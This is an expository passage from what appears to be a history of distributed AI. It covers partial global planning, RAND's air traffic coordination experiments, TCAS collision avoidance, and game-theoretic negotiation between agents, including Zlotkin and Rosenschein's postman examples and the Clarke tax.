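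When data are poor, the agents may do better to repeat some work. In the case with the echo, B's independent view of the overlap corrected A's mistake. Partial global planning therefore allows duplication where the answer is uncertain. It also lets agents reorder their work to help each other. B could start with times 5 to 7, where its data are good, and send those results early to help A interpret its own data. An overloaded agent can also hand tasks to a less busy one, through a more elaborate form of the contract net's task sharing.

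The agents may have different plans for a while, each working from outdated information about the others. Lesser accepted this because making them all update in step would be slow. The designers decide whether each agent computes the shared plans for itself or one agent computes them for a group.

### Keeping to the plan or changing it

Agents that share plans must balance being predictable against adapting to new circumstances, a tension Jennings later described for commitments. If B has arranged its work around receiving A's part of the track after 5 time units, and A turns to a more interesting signal after 3, B's arrangements are useless. In *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*, Durfee and Lesser (1988) argued that an agent whose plans have changed must decide whether to spend time reformulating the shared plan, or whether it is more efficient to work predictably with one that is slightly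 out of date. Their experiments in a simulated network showed that the balance between predictability and responsiveness affected how the network behaved.

Partial global planning lets agents deviate slightly from a plan without revising it. If agent A expects to finish after 6 time units instead of 5, it leaves the plan alone, and agent B waits one unit. If A expects to take 12, a new plan is probably worth the messages and computing time. Designers can also have agents overestimate how long their work will take, so that they miss fewer deadlines, but this leaves agents idle when work finishes early.

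Lesser concluded in his 1991 retrospective that partial global planning made the agents' activity much more coherent, though he gave no figures there. The group had to change the agents extensively, because an agent must have plans before it can describe them. Exchanging plans among all agents was infeasible even in a network of thirteen. By the earlier formula, one full exchange there takes 13 × 12 = 156 messages, and each agent must then interpret twelve plans. In larger networks the group reduced this work by having a few top-level agents compute the plans for the rest, which reintroduced a form of hierarchy. Lesser also doubted that the effort is worthwhile when the agents' tasks have little to do with each other.

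The method depends on agents that can predict their own work, which they can do only if they seldom drop one goal for another halfway through. It also works better when mistakes can be corrected. An agent tracking a vehicle can always replace a wrong guess later, so poor coordination among trackers only delays the answer. Among agents that control aircraft, poor coordination can cause a collision, which cannot be undone.

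Lesser's collaborators also had agents exchange tentative solutions when competing for resources. In Multi-Fireboss Phoenix, each agent plans how to fight the fires in its own region, and an agent with too few bulldozers can ask a neighbour to lend some. The neighbour's answer depends on its own plan, which it may be able to change, and the borrower's needs depend on how many bulldozers it can get and when. The agents exchange proposals until their plans are compatible. Others in the group applied similar methods to circuits in long-distance communication networks.

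### From shared plans to commitments

Partial global planning relied on knowledge specific to vehicle tracking, for example that two tracks might be parts of a single track. Keith Decker and Lesser replaced this knowledge with general relationships between tasks. One task may enable another, so that the second cannot start until the first is done, or it may inhibit, constrain or predict another. Agents that can recognise these relationships can coordinate in other domains too. The approach became known as generalized partial global planning.

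The generalized version is a family of coordination mechanisms from which agents choose according to the situation. It reflects the finding that no single organisation or coordination mechanism is best in every environment, which was the starting point of Decker's *Environment Centered Analysis and Design of Coordination Mechanisms* (1995).

By 1999 the group had a second version, GPGP2, which Wagner and colleagues described. Its agents resolve conflicts over tasks and resources by making specific commitments to each other. There are four types, shown here with promises that the two sensor agents might make:

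- Under a deadline commitment, B promises to finish its part of the track by time 40.
- Under an earliest-start-time commitment, A promises not to begin a task before time 20.
- Under a "do" commitment, B promises to carry out a particular task, such as classifying the aircraft.
- Under a "don't" commitment, A promises not to use a sensor that both agents share between times 0 and 15.

These commitments can settle conflicts that the contract net could not detect. Suppose A needs B's part of the track by time 40. To produce it, B needs the shared sensor from time 0 to time 15, but A was going to use the sensor then. The agents exchange their local plans and discover the clash. A promises to leave the sensor alone until time 15, and B promises its result by time 40. If A already knows that B needs the sensor, A can offer it in its first request and save a round of messages.

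Agents reach commitments by sending messages of fixed types: request, propose, accept, decline and counter-propose. For example, if agent B is busy, it may offer its result at time 50, and agent A may ask for time 45 instead. They stop when both accept, when they find that no commitment can satisfy both, or when further discussion would use too many resources. An agent may later withdraw from a commitment.

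The message types do not determine which agent should give way. To settle this, Wagner and colleagues attached to each commitment the difference in utility between having it and not having it, the same idea as Sandholm's marginal cost. Agents that share a goal compare these figures and choose the commitments that are best for the group, even if one agent has to give up its preferred plan.

Since a commitment can also clash with an agent's other work, each agent has a scheduler, which proposes a timetable, and a coordination module, which tries to obtain the commitments the timetable requires. If the module fails, it reports the obstacle as a new constraint and the scheduler tries again. The module can also reserve scarce resources before there is a full timetable. This reduces the risk of having to start over, but if every agent does it, agents may claim resources that others need more. When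 no timetable works, the agents can return to negotiating which goals to pursue.

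## Which aircraft should change course? The RAND experiments, 1981–1984

Aircraft on converging routes have less room for error than Lesser's vehicle trackers, because they must agree before they meet on which one will turn. From 1981 to 1984, a group at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in California, studied how aircraft could decide this among themselves, without a controller on the ground. DARPA funded the work.

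*Distributed Intelligence for Air Fleet Control* (Steeb, Cammarata and colleagues, 1981) described six ways to divide control among several processors and worked out one in detail, in which each aircraft has its own processor that infers what other aircraft intend, makes plans and communicates. *A Framework for Distributed Problem Solving* (McArthur, Steeb and Cammarata, 1982) set out a general design for such an agent. The group then built four versions of the air traffic system, each with a different policy for choosing which aircraft would change course. *Strategies of Cooperation in Distributed Problem Solving* (Cammarata, McArthur and Steeb, 1983) presented the policies, and *Distributed Problem Solving for Air Fleet Control* (Steeb, McArthur and colleagues, 1984) added findings on the fourth.

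### The simulated airspace

The airspace measured 14 by 23 miles. Aircraft entered at any time, from one of two airports or at one of ten points on the border, and each had an assigned destination. An agent on board each aircraft planned the route and flew it. The agent could sense the position, heading and speed of other aircraft within a limited range, but it learned their intended routes only from messages. Each aircraft could send at most 5 messages per 15 seconds. Messages always arrived intact, so the agents did not acknowledge or repeat them.

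Aircraft are in conflict when their current plans would bring them closer than the minimum separation. Ideally, exactly one of them changes course. If none does, the conflict remains, and if two do, they may cause a new one, for example by moving to the same side to avoid a head-on collision. Even a single detour can lead into the path of a third aircraft.

An agent also had to divide its time between sensing, reading and sending messages, checking routes for conflicts, repairing its own route and flying. It could interrupt any of these tasks when its information changed. If it received another aircraft's new plan while repairing its own route, for instance, it first checked whether the conflict still existed. If it had not found a repair within a set time and was not in immediate danger, it asked the other aircraft to try.

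### Four ways to choose

Under three of the policies, one aircraft did nearly all the work on a conflict, an arrangement the RAND group called task centralization:

1. The aircraft in the conflict choose one of their number as the replanner.
2. The others send the replanner their current routes and return to their own work.
3. The replanner looks for a change to its own route that removes the conflict.
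4. If it finds one, it sends the new route to every aircraft that had received the old one, and flies it.
5. If it fails, it asks another aircraft in the conflict to replan, and sends its own partial plan as a constraint.

The replanner's authority lasts for one conflict, and several aircraft can be replanners at once in different parts of the airspace. Having one replanner per conflict makes two aircraft less likely to act inconsistently. But the replanner can change only its own course, so it cannot find a solution in which two aircraft each turn a little. Later programs for warehouse robots search for such joint solutions.

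The three policies differ in the first step:

- **Shared convention.** Each aircraft applies the same fixed rules to the positions, headings and speeds that it senses, and works out which one should replan. This takes no negotiation, much as drivers at a junction need none if they know the rules of the road.
- **Least constrained.** The aircraft send each other a score that combines the number of aircraft nearby, the fuel remaining, the distance to the destination and the message load. The one with the most freedom to change its route replans.
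- **Most knowledgeable, least committed.** The aircraft again exchange scores, but the best candidate is the one that knows most about the others' routes and whose own route is known to the fewest.

The "least committed" part treats an announced route as something other agents rely on. Suppose aircraft A has sent its route to five others and aircraft B to none. If A turns, those five have wrong information until A sends five more messages, and each must then check for new conflicts. B can turn without making any other agent's information wrong. Steeb and colleagues summed up the rule as "Don't do the unexpected." The rule anticipates the idea of commitment that Jennings and others developed in the 1990s, although an aircraft under this policy did not promise to keep to the route it announced.

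The fourth policy, task sharing, separates planning from flying. The aircraft negotiate twice, first to find the one that knows the most and then to find the one with the most freedom to move. If these are A and B, B sends its route to A, and A plans a new route for B. B then sends the new route to the aircraft that had the old one, and flies it. Each job goes to the aircraft best suited to it, but the extra negotiation takes more messages, and a failure between A and B could leave the conflict unresolved.

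### Results

The group ran the three centralized policies on eight scenarios, each of which specified the number of aircraft, when and where they entered, and where they had to leave. The table gives averages over the eight scenarios.

| | Shared convention | Least constrained | Most knowledgeable, least committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per aircraft | 10.9 | 28.6 | 28.2 |
| Processor seconds per aircraft | 1,265 | 1,726 | 1,651 |
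| Near misses or collisions per scenario | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Fuel units used | 96 | 108 | 101 |

The least constrained policy was the safest. It had two thirds fewer near misses and collisions than the shared convention, but it took 2.6 times as many messages, 36% more computing and 12.5% more fuel. The shared convention may have used less fuel partly because aircraft that failed to avoid each other burned no fuel on detours.

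The shared convention worked well in simple conflicts but broke down in those involving three or four aircraft. With two aircraft in open sky, either can usually turn, so it hardly matters which one the rule picks. With four, some may have no safe turn, and an arbitrary rule can easily pick one of those. That aircraft then spends time on a search that cannot succeed and has to ask another to try. Limited sensing may have made this worse, because one aircraft can sense a neighbour that another cannot, so they may apply the same rules to different information.

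The least constrained policy did best in these crowded situations. The aircraft it selected tended to be at the edge of the group, where it could find a detour that was unavailable to aircraft in the middle.

The policy of having the most knowledgeable aircraft replan did best in conflicts between two or three aircraft with few possible solutions. When the replanner succeeded, its new route was less likely to cause further conflicts, because it knew more of the surrounding traffic. In complex situations, a wrong choice of replanner was often catastrophic. Suppose A has received the routes of B, C and D, while each of those knows only a little about the others. A tries to replan first but can't find a safe route, so it asks B to replan. B can find a route that avoids A, but it may lead into C, whose plans B has never seen. The policy kept the other aircraft ignorant because they sent their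 routes to the replanner and not to each other. The replanner also learned more each time, so it was likely to be chosen in the next conflict too, whether or not it had room to turn.

The group had feared that each change of route would set off further changes as agents rechecked their plans, but this happened only a few times under the least constrained policy. They had also expected the most knowledgeable policy to overload a few agents while the rest sat idle, but saw this only in the easier scenarios. The "least committed" rule was meant partly to save messages, yet the two policies that used scores differed by only 0.4 messages per aircraft. Steeb and colleagues did find fewer retransmissions after a successful replan, so other messages must have offset most of the saving.

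The 1984 report has no figures for task sharing. Steeb and colleagues tested it later and less thoroughly, and described it as often effective when the parts of a conflict were easy to separate. That gives some support to having one agent plan for another, but it does not show that task sharing beats the least constrained policy, or how many messages it needs.

### How much eight scenarios can show

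Steeb and colleagues called their experiments "rudimentary". If they ran each scenario once per policy, the averages correspond to 34 near misses or collisions in total under the shared convention, 11 under the least constrained policy and 18 under the most knowledgeable. The gap between 34 and 11 is large and has a clear explanation, but one or two crowded scenarios could have produced the seven-event difference between 11 and 18. There are no figures for individual scenarios to check this.

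The averages also depend on the mix of scenarios, which the group designed to bring out the policies' strengths and weaknesses rather than sampling them from real traffic. A set with more two-aircraft conflicts would have made the shared convention look better. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where each policy fails than of which is best overall. They also did not test a single controller that plans for all the aircraft, so they cannot show what the aircraft lost without one.

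None of the policies was close to practical use. Even with perfect communication, the best one averaged more than one near miss or collision per scenario. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour crosses 23 miles in under five minutes, but the agents used 21 to 29 minutes of computing per aircraft on Xerox 1100 workstations. Faster computers have since removed that obstacle. The message limit was less restrictive. It would allow about 90 messages in such a crossing, and the agents sent fewer than 30, so it probably mattered only when several conflicts occurred at once.

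### Electing a leader in a fleet

The group next applied the idea of a temporary leader to fleets of remotely piloted surveillance aircraft, now called drones. In the first version, three aircraft flew in formation and negotiated a change of leader when necessary. The leader planned its own path and sent the others its course and the desired spacing, and they planned paths to reach their positions without colliding. The group avoided a design in which any aircraft could command any other, because it could lead to deadlock or circular chains of commands.

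Later versions added enemy radar, missile sites and unreliable messages. The aircraft used more criteria to choose a leader, including what each knew about the task, the strength of its communication links and its position. For example, if the leader of a spread-out formation sensed a missile site with enough confidence, it handed the lead to an aircraft on the far side, and the fleet followed that aircraft around the site in a line.

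Steeb and colleagues compared two ways to elect a new leader among N aircraft. If the old leader organises the election, one aircraft reports a problem, the leader asks the other N − 1 for their scores, they reply, and the leader announces the result, which takes 3N − 2 messages. If the aircraft volunteer their scores to each other instead, the election takes (N² + 3N − 4)/2 messages. Both methods take 7 messages for three aircraft, but the leader-run election takes 13 for five aircraft and 28 for ten, compared with 18 and 63 for the other method. The leader-run election takes at least one more stage, and it fails if the old leader is lost, which is a likely reason for needing a new one in a hostile area. The group demonstrated these systems but ran no formal experiments with them.

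### How airliners avoid the same manoeuvre

Real airliners still rely on ground controllers to keep them apart. If that fails, they use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the controllers. A booklet on TCAS from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces the system's history to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Early designs did not require the aircraft to cooperate, and they failed because two aircraft need a reliable link to choose manoeuvres that do not conflict. RAND's agents later faced the same problem of choosing compatible manoeuvres.

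The version in use on airliners, TCAS II, works as follows:

1. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio devices that also answer ground radar, and tracks their distance, altitude and direction.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart that close at 480 knots have 30 seconds.
3. It first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it recommends a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb.
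4. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate over the data link so that their advisories are complementary, with one aircraft passing above and the other below.

Both units might choose "climb" at nearly the same moment. The *SIR Final Report* (2004) from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic safety, describes the fixed rule that settles this. Every transponder of the relevant type has a unique address, and the aircraft with the lower address is the "master" and controls the choice of direction. The other unit reverses its advisory if necessary.

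This is a shared convention in RAND's sense, because it decides which aircraft gives way by a criterion unrelated to suitability. It works better here because the aircraft only have to choose which one goes up, and in most encounters either choice will do. It also helps that both aircraft know the two addresses for certain, whereas RAND's aircraft had to apply their rules to whatever they could sense.

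The rule causes trouble when a pilot disobeys an advisory. In July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, after a controller told one crew to descend while its TCAS advised a climb. The crew descended, and so did the other crew, as its own TCAS advised. To recover, the units have to reverse their advisories in time. But according to EUROCONTROL, only the master could start a reversal, so one proposed correction could help in only half of the cases it was designed for.

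Version 7.1 of TCAS, whose standard the FAA dates to June 2008, has better reversal logic. The system monitors whether each aircraft is following its advisory and reverses the advisories if one is not, as *TCAS RA Reversal* explains. In 2009, MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated this logic on more than eight million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, based on tracks recorded in US airspace. The tests included encounters in which one pilot ignored the advisory, and checked that the new logic did no harm when both pilots complied. RAND's eight scenarios, by contrast, had assumed that every agent would fly its agreed route.

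The FAA also reported safety studies in which TCAS reduced near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it, though TCAS itself would cause a few of those that remained. The studies compared TCAS with having no last-resort system, and they assumed that controllers had already separated most of the traffic.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, keeps the coordination between aircraft but changes how each unit selects its advice. TCAS II follows handwritten rules, while ACAS X looks up the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in tables precomputed from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, made ACAS X an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 from November 2022 in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. The two systems are fully interoperable, and ICAO expects ACAS X to produce fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals.

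### Keeping drones apart

The ACAS X family includes ACAS Xu for larger drones and ACAS sXu for small ones. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), neither had been approved for European airspace when the guide was published that April. Keeping drones apart there therefore depends largely on planning before take-off. In airspace that a European country has designated as "U-space", under EU rules that have applied since 2023, a drone operator must submit each planned flight to a service provider, which checks it against flights already authorised. Among flights of equal priority, the one submitted first keeps its route. If conflicting requests go to different providers, the providers need an arrangement for resolving them.

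First come, first served is a convention that requires no comparison of the drones' situations. It also has much the same effect as RAND's "least committed" rule. The last operator to file, whose route nobody has yet taken into account, must replan, while those that have already announced their routes can keep them. But a drone with little battery left may have to fly a longer route because its operator filed a minute late, which the least constrained policy would have tried to prevent.

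### Did RAND influence any of this?

RAND's work is unlikely to have influenced the basic design of TCAS. The FAA chose TCAS in June 1981 and based it on a mid-1970s system that already provided for coordinated escape manoeuvres. RAND's first report on air fleets came out that October. The FAA's history of TCAS, which runs from the Grand Canyon collision to version 7.1, does not mention RAND. RAND's policies probably resemble the rules for airliners and drones because both address the same problem.

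The documented connections are to other work in DAI. Steeb and colleagues cited the contract net as one way to assign roles among agents, and took the term "murmuring" from Lesser for repeating a message in case the first copy is lost. Jennings cited the 1983 paper when listing air traffic control among naturally distributed problems.

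## Bargaining between self-interested agents, 1985–1998

RAND's aircraft flew a detour when their scores required one, because a single team had designed them all and none had anything to gain by refusing. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, objected that virtually all DAI researchers had assumed such agents. They called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and gave cases where it fails. Army vehicles from two allied countries may meet in the field with different missions. Two programs that keep different people's diaries have to arrange a meeting, and each should press for the hour that suits its owner. Even enemies may both gain by avoiding a fight for the moment. Rosenschein and Genesereth thought a theory of bargaining would also help robots that share a goal, such as building a space station, because surprises like low fuel would keep bringing their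 subgoals into conflict.

In their model, each agent announces the set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fair arbiter picks one outcome from the overlap and every agent must carry out its part. Otherwise each agent does what it had already planned.

Suppose the two telephone controllers belong to rival companies, and each must decide whether to lend the other its spare capacity. If both lend, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one lends, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. In this prisoner's dilemma, each controller gains more by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and gain 1. If they can make binding offers, each listing the outcomes it will accept, neither has a reason to accept lending alone. Each can work out that the other will refuse to lend alone too, so it loses nothing by adding "both lend" to its own list. Both do so, and each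 gains 3.

The dilemma disappears because the model assumes that something compels agents to keep their deals, which is a strong assumption for rival companies. The model also works poorly when agents must divide a gain. Suppose the possible deals are worth (5, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 5) to the two agents. An agent that expects the other to accept anything worth 2 or more should list only the deal that gives it 5. If both reason this way, their lists do not overlap, and since each can make only one offer, neither can back down and they get no deal.

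### Two postmen exchange letters

Gilad Zlotkin joined Rosenschein to work out a negotiation with several rounds. In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) imagined two postmen who start from the same post office, each with a bag of letters, and must return there when they finish. Their only effort is walking, and they may both walk less if they exchange letters.

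For example, suppose one road runs 3 km east from the post office and another 3 km west, with a house at the end of each. Each postman has a letter for both houses and would walk 12 km alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's definitions then work as follows:

- A deal is a division of all the letters between the two agents. One deal gives A the eastern letters and B the western ones.
- An agent's utility from a deal is its cost of working alone minus its cost under the deal. Under the east–west deal, each walks 6 km, so each has a utility of 12 − 6 = 6.
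- The conflict deal, in which each agent delivers its own letters, is what happens if they fail to agree. Its utility is 0 for both.
- A deal is individually rational if neither agent's utility is below 0.
- A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal is better for one agent and at least as good for the other.
- The negotiation set contains the deals that are both individually rational and Pareto optimal. Here it includes the east–west split, worth (6, 6), and the deals in which one postman delivers everything, worth (0, 12) and (12, 0).

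The postmen always have at least one such deal, because delivering two sets of letters in one trip never requires more travel than delivering them in two.

### The monotonic concession protocol

Under Zlotkin and Rosenschein's protocol, the agents make offers in rounds:

1. Both agents propose a deal from the negotiation set at the same time.
2. If A's proposal gives B at least as much as B's own proposal does, they adopt A's proposal, and the reverse. If both proposals pass this test, they adopt the one with the larger product of utilities, or toss a coin if the products are equal.
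3. Otherwise they go to another round, in which each agent may repeat its offer or concede. It may never ask for more than it asked for before.
4. If neither concedes, the negotiation ends with the conflict deal.

Negotiation must end, because the number of deals is finite and every round without a concession is the last. The protocol does not determine which agent should concede. For this, Zlotkin and Rosenschein used a strategy named after Frederik Zeuthen, a Danish economist who had studied wage bargaining. Each agent calculates its risk:

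risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / utility of own offer

An agent's risk is what it loses by accepting the other's offer, divided by what it loses if the negotiation fails. If its risk is 0.8, the agent should stand firm as long as it thinks the chance that the other will also stand firm is 80% or less. The agent with the lower risk has relatively more to lose from a breakdown, so it concedes just enough to make the other agent's risk the lower one. If the risks are equal, both concede.

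Suppose there are four deals, worth (10, 2), (8, 5), (5, 7) and (2, 8) to agents A and B. Each agent first proposes the deal it likes best.

| Round | A offers | B offers | A's risk | B's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 2) | (2, 8) | (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8 | (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75 | B |
| 2 | (10, 2) | (5, 7) | (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5 | (7 − 2)/7 = 0.71 | A |
| 3 | (8, 5) | (5, 7) | (8 − 5)/8 = 0.375 | (7 − 5)/7 = 0.29 | B |

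B next concedes to (8, 5), which A has already offered, so they agree on it. This deal has the largest product of utilities of the four, 8 × 5 = 40, compared with 20, 35 and 16 for the others.

Suppose A's offer is worth a to A and b to B, and B's offer is worth a′ to A and b′ to B. A's risk is 1 − a′/a and B's is 1 − b/b′, so A's risk is lower when a′/a is greater than b/b′, that is, when a′b′ is greater than ab. The agent with the lower risk concedes, and this is always the agent whose offer has the smaller product. The offers therefore move towards the deal with the largest product. This deal is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash derived in 1950 from general conditions that a fair and efficient bargain should meet.

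### A weakness in the last round

A designer can safely publish an agent's strategy only if the strategy is in equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better against it by using a different one. The Zeuthen strategy is not in equilibrium. Suppose each postman has one letter for the same house, 5 km away. In the first round, each proposes that the other deliver both letters. Their risks are equal, so both concede, and they toss a coin to decide who delivers both. Each saves 5 km on average. But if B knows that A follows the strategy, B can stand firm while A concedes, and save 10 km for certain.

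To repair this, Zlotkin and Rosenschein had agents choose at random whether to concede in such a last round. If each would get 6 from its own offer and 4 from the other's, each should concede with probability 2 × 4/(6 + 4) = 0.8. Neither agent can then gain by deviating, but 4% of the time both stand firm and get nothing. The repair fails when conceding is worth nothing, as in the case of the single house. The formula then gives a probability of 0, so both postmen always stand firm and walk to the house.

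Allowing agents to offer lotteries from the start works much better. In a "mixed" deal, the agents agree on a division of the letters and on the odds of each agent taking each part. For the single house, they can agree that each will deliver both letters with probability one half. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that the Zeuthen strategy is in equilibrium when agents negotiate over mixed deals, and that it gives both the same expected utility. They also found that agents can always do as well as possible with an "all-or-nothing" deal, in which one agent does all the work and a lottery decides which. This holds only if agents do not care about time. If both had to wait at the post office until the last letter was delivered, they might prefer to split the work.

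### When no deal suits both agents

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) extended the theory from postmen, who never get in each other's way, to agents whose actions have side effects and often interfere with one another. Its everyday example is a married couple with one car. The best plan for either spouse alone is to drive to work, but this leaves the other without a car. If the husband drops his wife off on the way, both get to work, but he travels further than if he lived alone.

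Agents may have no acceptable deal for three reasons. Their goals may contradict each other, as when two companies both need the last free circuit. Their goals may be compatible in principle, but no available actions can bring about both. Or the agents could achieve both goals, but only with more work than at least one of them will accept. Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrated the last case with two robots rearranging blocks on a crowded table. Each could reach its own goal with two operations, but reaching both goals takes at least eight, so at least one robot would be better off alone.

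A weighted coin toss can make an uneven plan acceptable to both agents. Suppose two agents can reach both their goals through a plan with one role that takes 6 units of work and another that takes 3, or through a plan with two roles that take 5 each. The first plan takes less work overall, but neither agent wants the larger role. If A would have done 8 units alone and B would have done 6, they can toss a coin that gives A the larger role with probability 5/6. A's expected work is then 5.5 units and B's is 3.5, so each saves 2.5.

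If the goals contradict each other, a coin toss can also decide which agent gets its way. Suppose each agent values its goal at 12 operations and needs 10 to reach it alone. The winner of the toss gains 2 and the loser nothing, so each expects to gain 1. But the agents may be able to do better by cooperating before the toss. Two robots might both want to reverse a pair of stacked blocks but disagree about where a third block should go. A robot that can hold only one block needs eight operations to reverse the pair alone. Two robots need only four, because each can hold a block while the other works. They can reverse the pair together, using two operations each, and then toss a coin for the third block, which the winner moves with two more. The winner gains 12 − 4 = 8, the loser loses 2, and each expects to gain 3 instead of 1.

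This scheme depends on the loser accepting the result after it has done its share of the joint work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that designers would build agents to keep public commitments, and that others could monitor and, if necessary, enforce those commitments. They also assumed that all agents have the same abilities, that agents cannot compensate each other with money, and that each negotiation stands alone, so an agent cannot build a reputation. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, noted that they distinguished three types of domain and worked out a separate strategy for each. The three types were task-oriented domains, like the postmen's, state-oriented domains, like the robots', and worth-oriented domains, in which an agent can partially achieve its goal.

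### Hiding letters and inventing them

The concession protocol requires each postman to know the other's letters. If they don't, they can announce their letters before they bargain, which gives each a chance to lie.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein showed how a postman can gain by hiding a letter. In their example, postmen A and B start and finish at a post office on an 8 km ring road. A has one letter for a house 1 km away in one direction and another for a house 3 km away in the other direction. B has a letter for a house 4 km away, on the far side of the ring. Each would walk 8 km alone, but one postman could deliver all three letters in 8 km. If both tell the truth, they toss a coin to decide who walks the whole round, and each saves 4 km on average.

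Now suppose A hides the letter for the near house. A would have to walk only 6 km to deliver its remaining letter, so it cannot reasonably agree to walk 8 km to the far side. If the agents cannot offer lotteries, the only deal left is for B to deliver both disclosed letters. A then walks 2 km to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6 km, while B saves nothing. B cannot discover the lie.

If the agents can offer lotteries, lying leaves A worse off. A seems to have less work to save, so under the rule of equal gains it makes the trip round the ring with probability 3/8. With probability 5/8, B makes the trip, and A still has to walk 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. A's expected cost is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 km, so it saves 3.75 km, compared with 4 km if it had been honest.

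A postman can also invent a letter. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, A claims to have a letter for a house beyond one that both postmen must visit. B agrees that A should serve that end of town, and A turns back at the last real house. The lie raises A's saving from 3 to 4. If a lottery assigns the deliveries, the lie becomes risky, because B may have to deliver the phantom letter and ask A for it. Telling the truth is then the best strategy, provided the penalty for being caught lying is severe enough.

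The two researchers later found a gap in this defence. An agent may be able to produce its invented task on demand, for example by writing a letter to a house where it has no business, and such a "decoy" can benefit the agent even under a lottery. They proved that an agent never gains by lying with all-or-nothing deals if the costs are concave, meaning that a new task never adds more cost to a large set of tasks than to a smaller set within it. Postmen's costs are concave if the roads branch like a tree, but not necessarily if they form a ring. A designer therefore has to know the structure of the agents' costs before trusting the tasks they declare.

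### A tax that makes honest votes pay

Groups of more than two agents often have to choose one plan for everyone. In 1991, Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed making this choice with the Clarke tax, a voting method named after the economist Edward Clarke. Each agent declares how much it prefers one plan to another. The plan with the higher total wins, and any agent whose vote changed the result pays a tax equal to the net loss it caused the others.

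Suppose A prefers plan P by 6, C prefers P by 3, and B prefers plan Q by 4. P wins by 9 to 4. Without A's vote, Q would have won by 4 to 3, so A pays 4 − 3 = 1. Without C's vote, P would still have won by 6 to 4, so C pays nothing. B also pays nothing, because its vote did not change the result.

An agent cannot gain by misstating its preference. If B claims Q is worth 10 to it, Q wins 10 to 9, but B must pay 9 for a result worth only 4. If A tries to reduce its tax by claiming a preference of 2, P still wins 5 to 4, and A pays the same tax of 1, because its tax depends only on the other agents' votes. If A claims less than 1, P loses and A gives up a gain of 6 to avoid a tax of 1.

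No agent needs to be in charge of the count, since each can work out the result and the taxes from the votes. But the agents need a common currency, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein had ruled out for their robots. The tax money also has to leave the group, because an agent that expected to get some of it back might vote differently to increase the tax.

But two agents can cheat together. If C claims that P is worth 5 to it, P would win even without A's vote, so A's tax falls to 0 and C still pays nothing. The method also depends on every vote arriving. If the group loses C's vote, A's tax rises from 1 to 4.

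### Objections: information, computing power and time

Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved their results for idealised agents, and critics objected to the idealisation. Competing companies seldom know each other's costs. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Competitive Scenarios*, Fuchs pointed out that a company will keep its plans, goals and strategies private so that rivals cannot exploit them, and may lie about whatever it discloses. Fuchs therefore required that agents be free to choose their own strategies and keep them secret. Fuchs also ruled out an arbitrator and any role that gives one side an advantage, since companies would refuse to negotiate on such terms.

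The theory also assumes that both agents can compute everything they need. Finding the shortest round trip is already hard, and twenty letters can be divided between two postmen in more than a million (2²⁰) ways. An agent with a faster computer may find good deals that the other misses. Zlotkin and Rosenschein explicitly left the computational problem for later.

Finally, the postmen can bargain for as many rounds as they like at no cost. Sarit Kraus, Jonathan Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin studied agents for which time matters, using a model in which the agents take turns to make offers. The agent that receives an offer may accept it, reject it or leave the negotiation. Suppose a deal is worth 12 in total now, 8 in the next round and 4 in the round after that, when negotiations end. The agents can reason backwards:

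1. In round 3, A makes the offer and can keep all 4, because B would otherwise get nothing.
2. In round 2, B makes the offer. It must give A the 4 that A could get by waiting, and keeps the other 4.
3. In round 1, A makes the offer. It must give B the 4 that B could get by waiting, and keeps 8.

A therefore offers B 4 in the first round, and B accepts. The deal depends on the losses that delay would cause, even though no delay occurs. Kraus and colleagues found that agents reach agreement quickly in many situations, including some where one agent benefits from delay, for example because it is already using a resource the other is waiting for. They also studied cases with incomplete information, in which agents still need some idea of what the other side might want. Kraus later studied agents that hire each other for payment, which removes the ban on money.

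In Fuchs's factory schedules, an agent with an order to fill sends requests to agents that control machines, and they exchange counterproposals about price and time slot. To prepare a counterproposal, an agent calculates its profit for a range of values around the other's proposal, including the cost of cancelling work already scheduled. The longer they haggle, the more the order agent loses by missing its deadline, so it eventually takes a poor offer or gives up. Fuchs conceded that two irrational agents may never reach a sensible result.

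### Concession by formula, and a trial at British Telecom

Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Jennings took a more practical approach in 1998. They gave each agent simple formulas for making concessions, so that it needed neither the other side's utilities nor a search through all the deals. With a time-dependent tactic, a buyer that opens at price m, will pay at most M and has a deadline T makes the following offer at time t:

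offer = m + (M − m) × (t/T)^(1/β)

The number β determines how quickly an agent concedes. Suppose the buyer opens at 100, will pay up to 200, and has used half its time. With β = 1, it concedes steadily and offers 150. With β = 2, it concedes early and offers 171. With β = 1/2, it holds out until near the deadline and offers 125. Negotiators call this last pattern "Boulware" behaviour, after a General Electric executive known for making one firm offer in wage talks.

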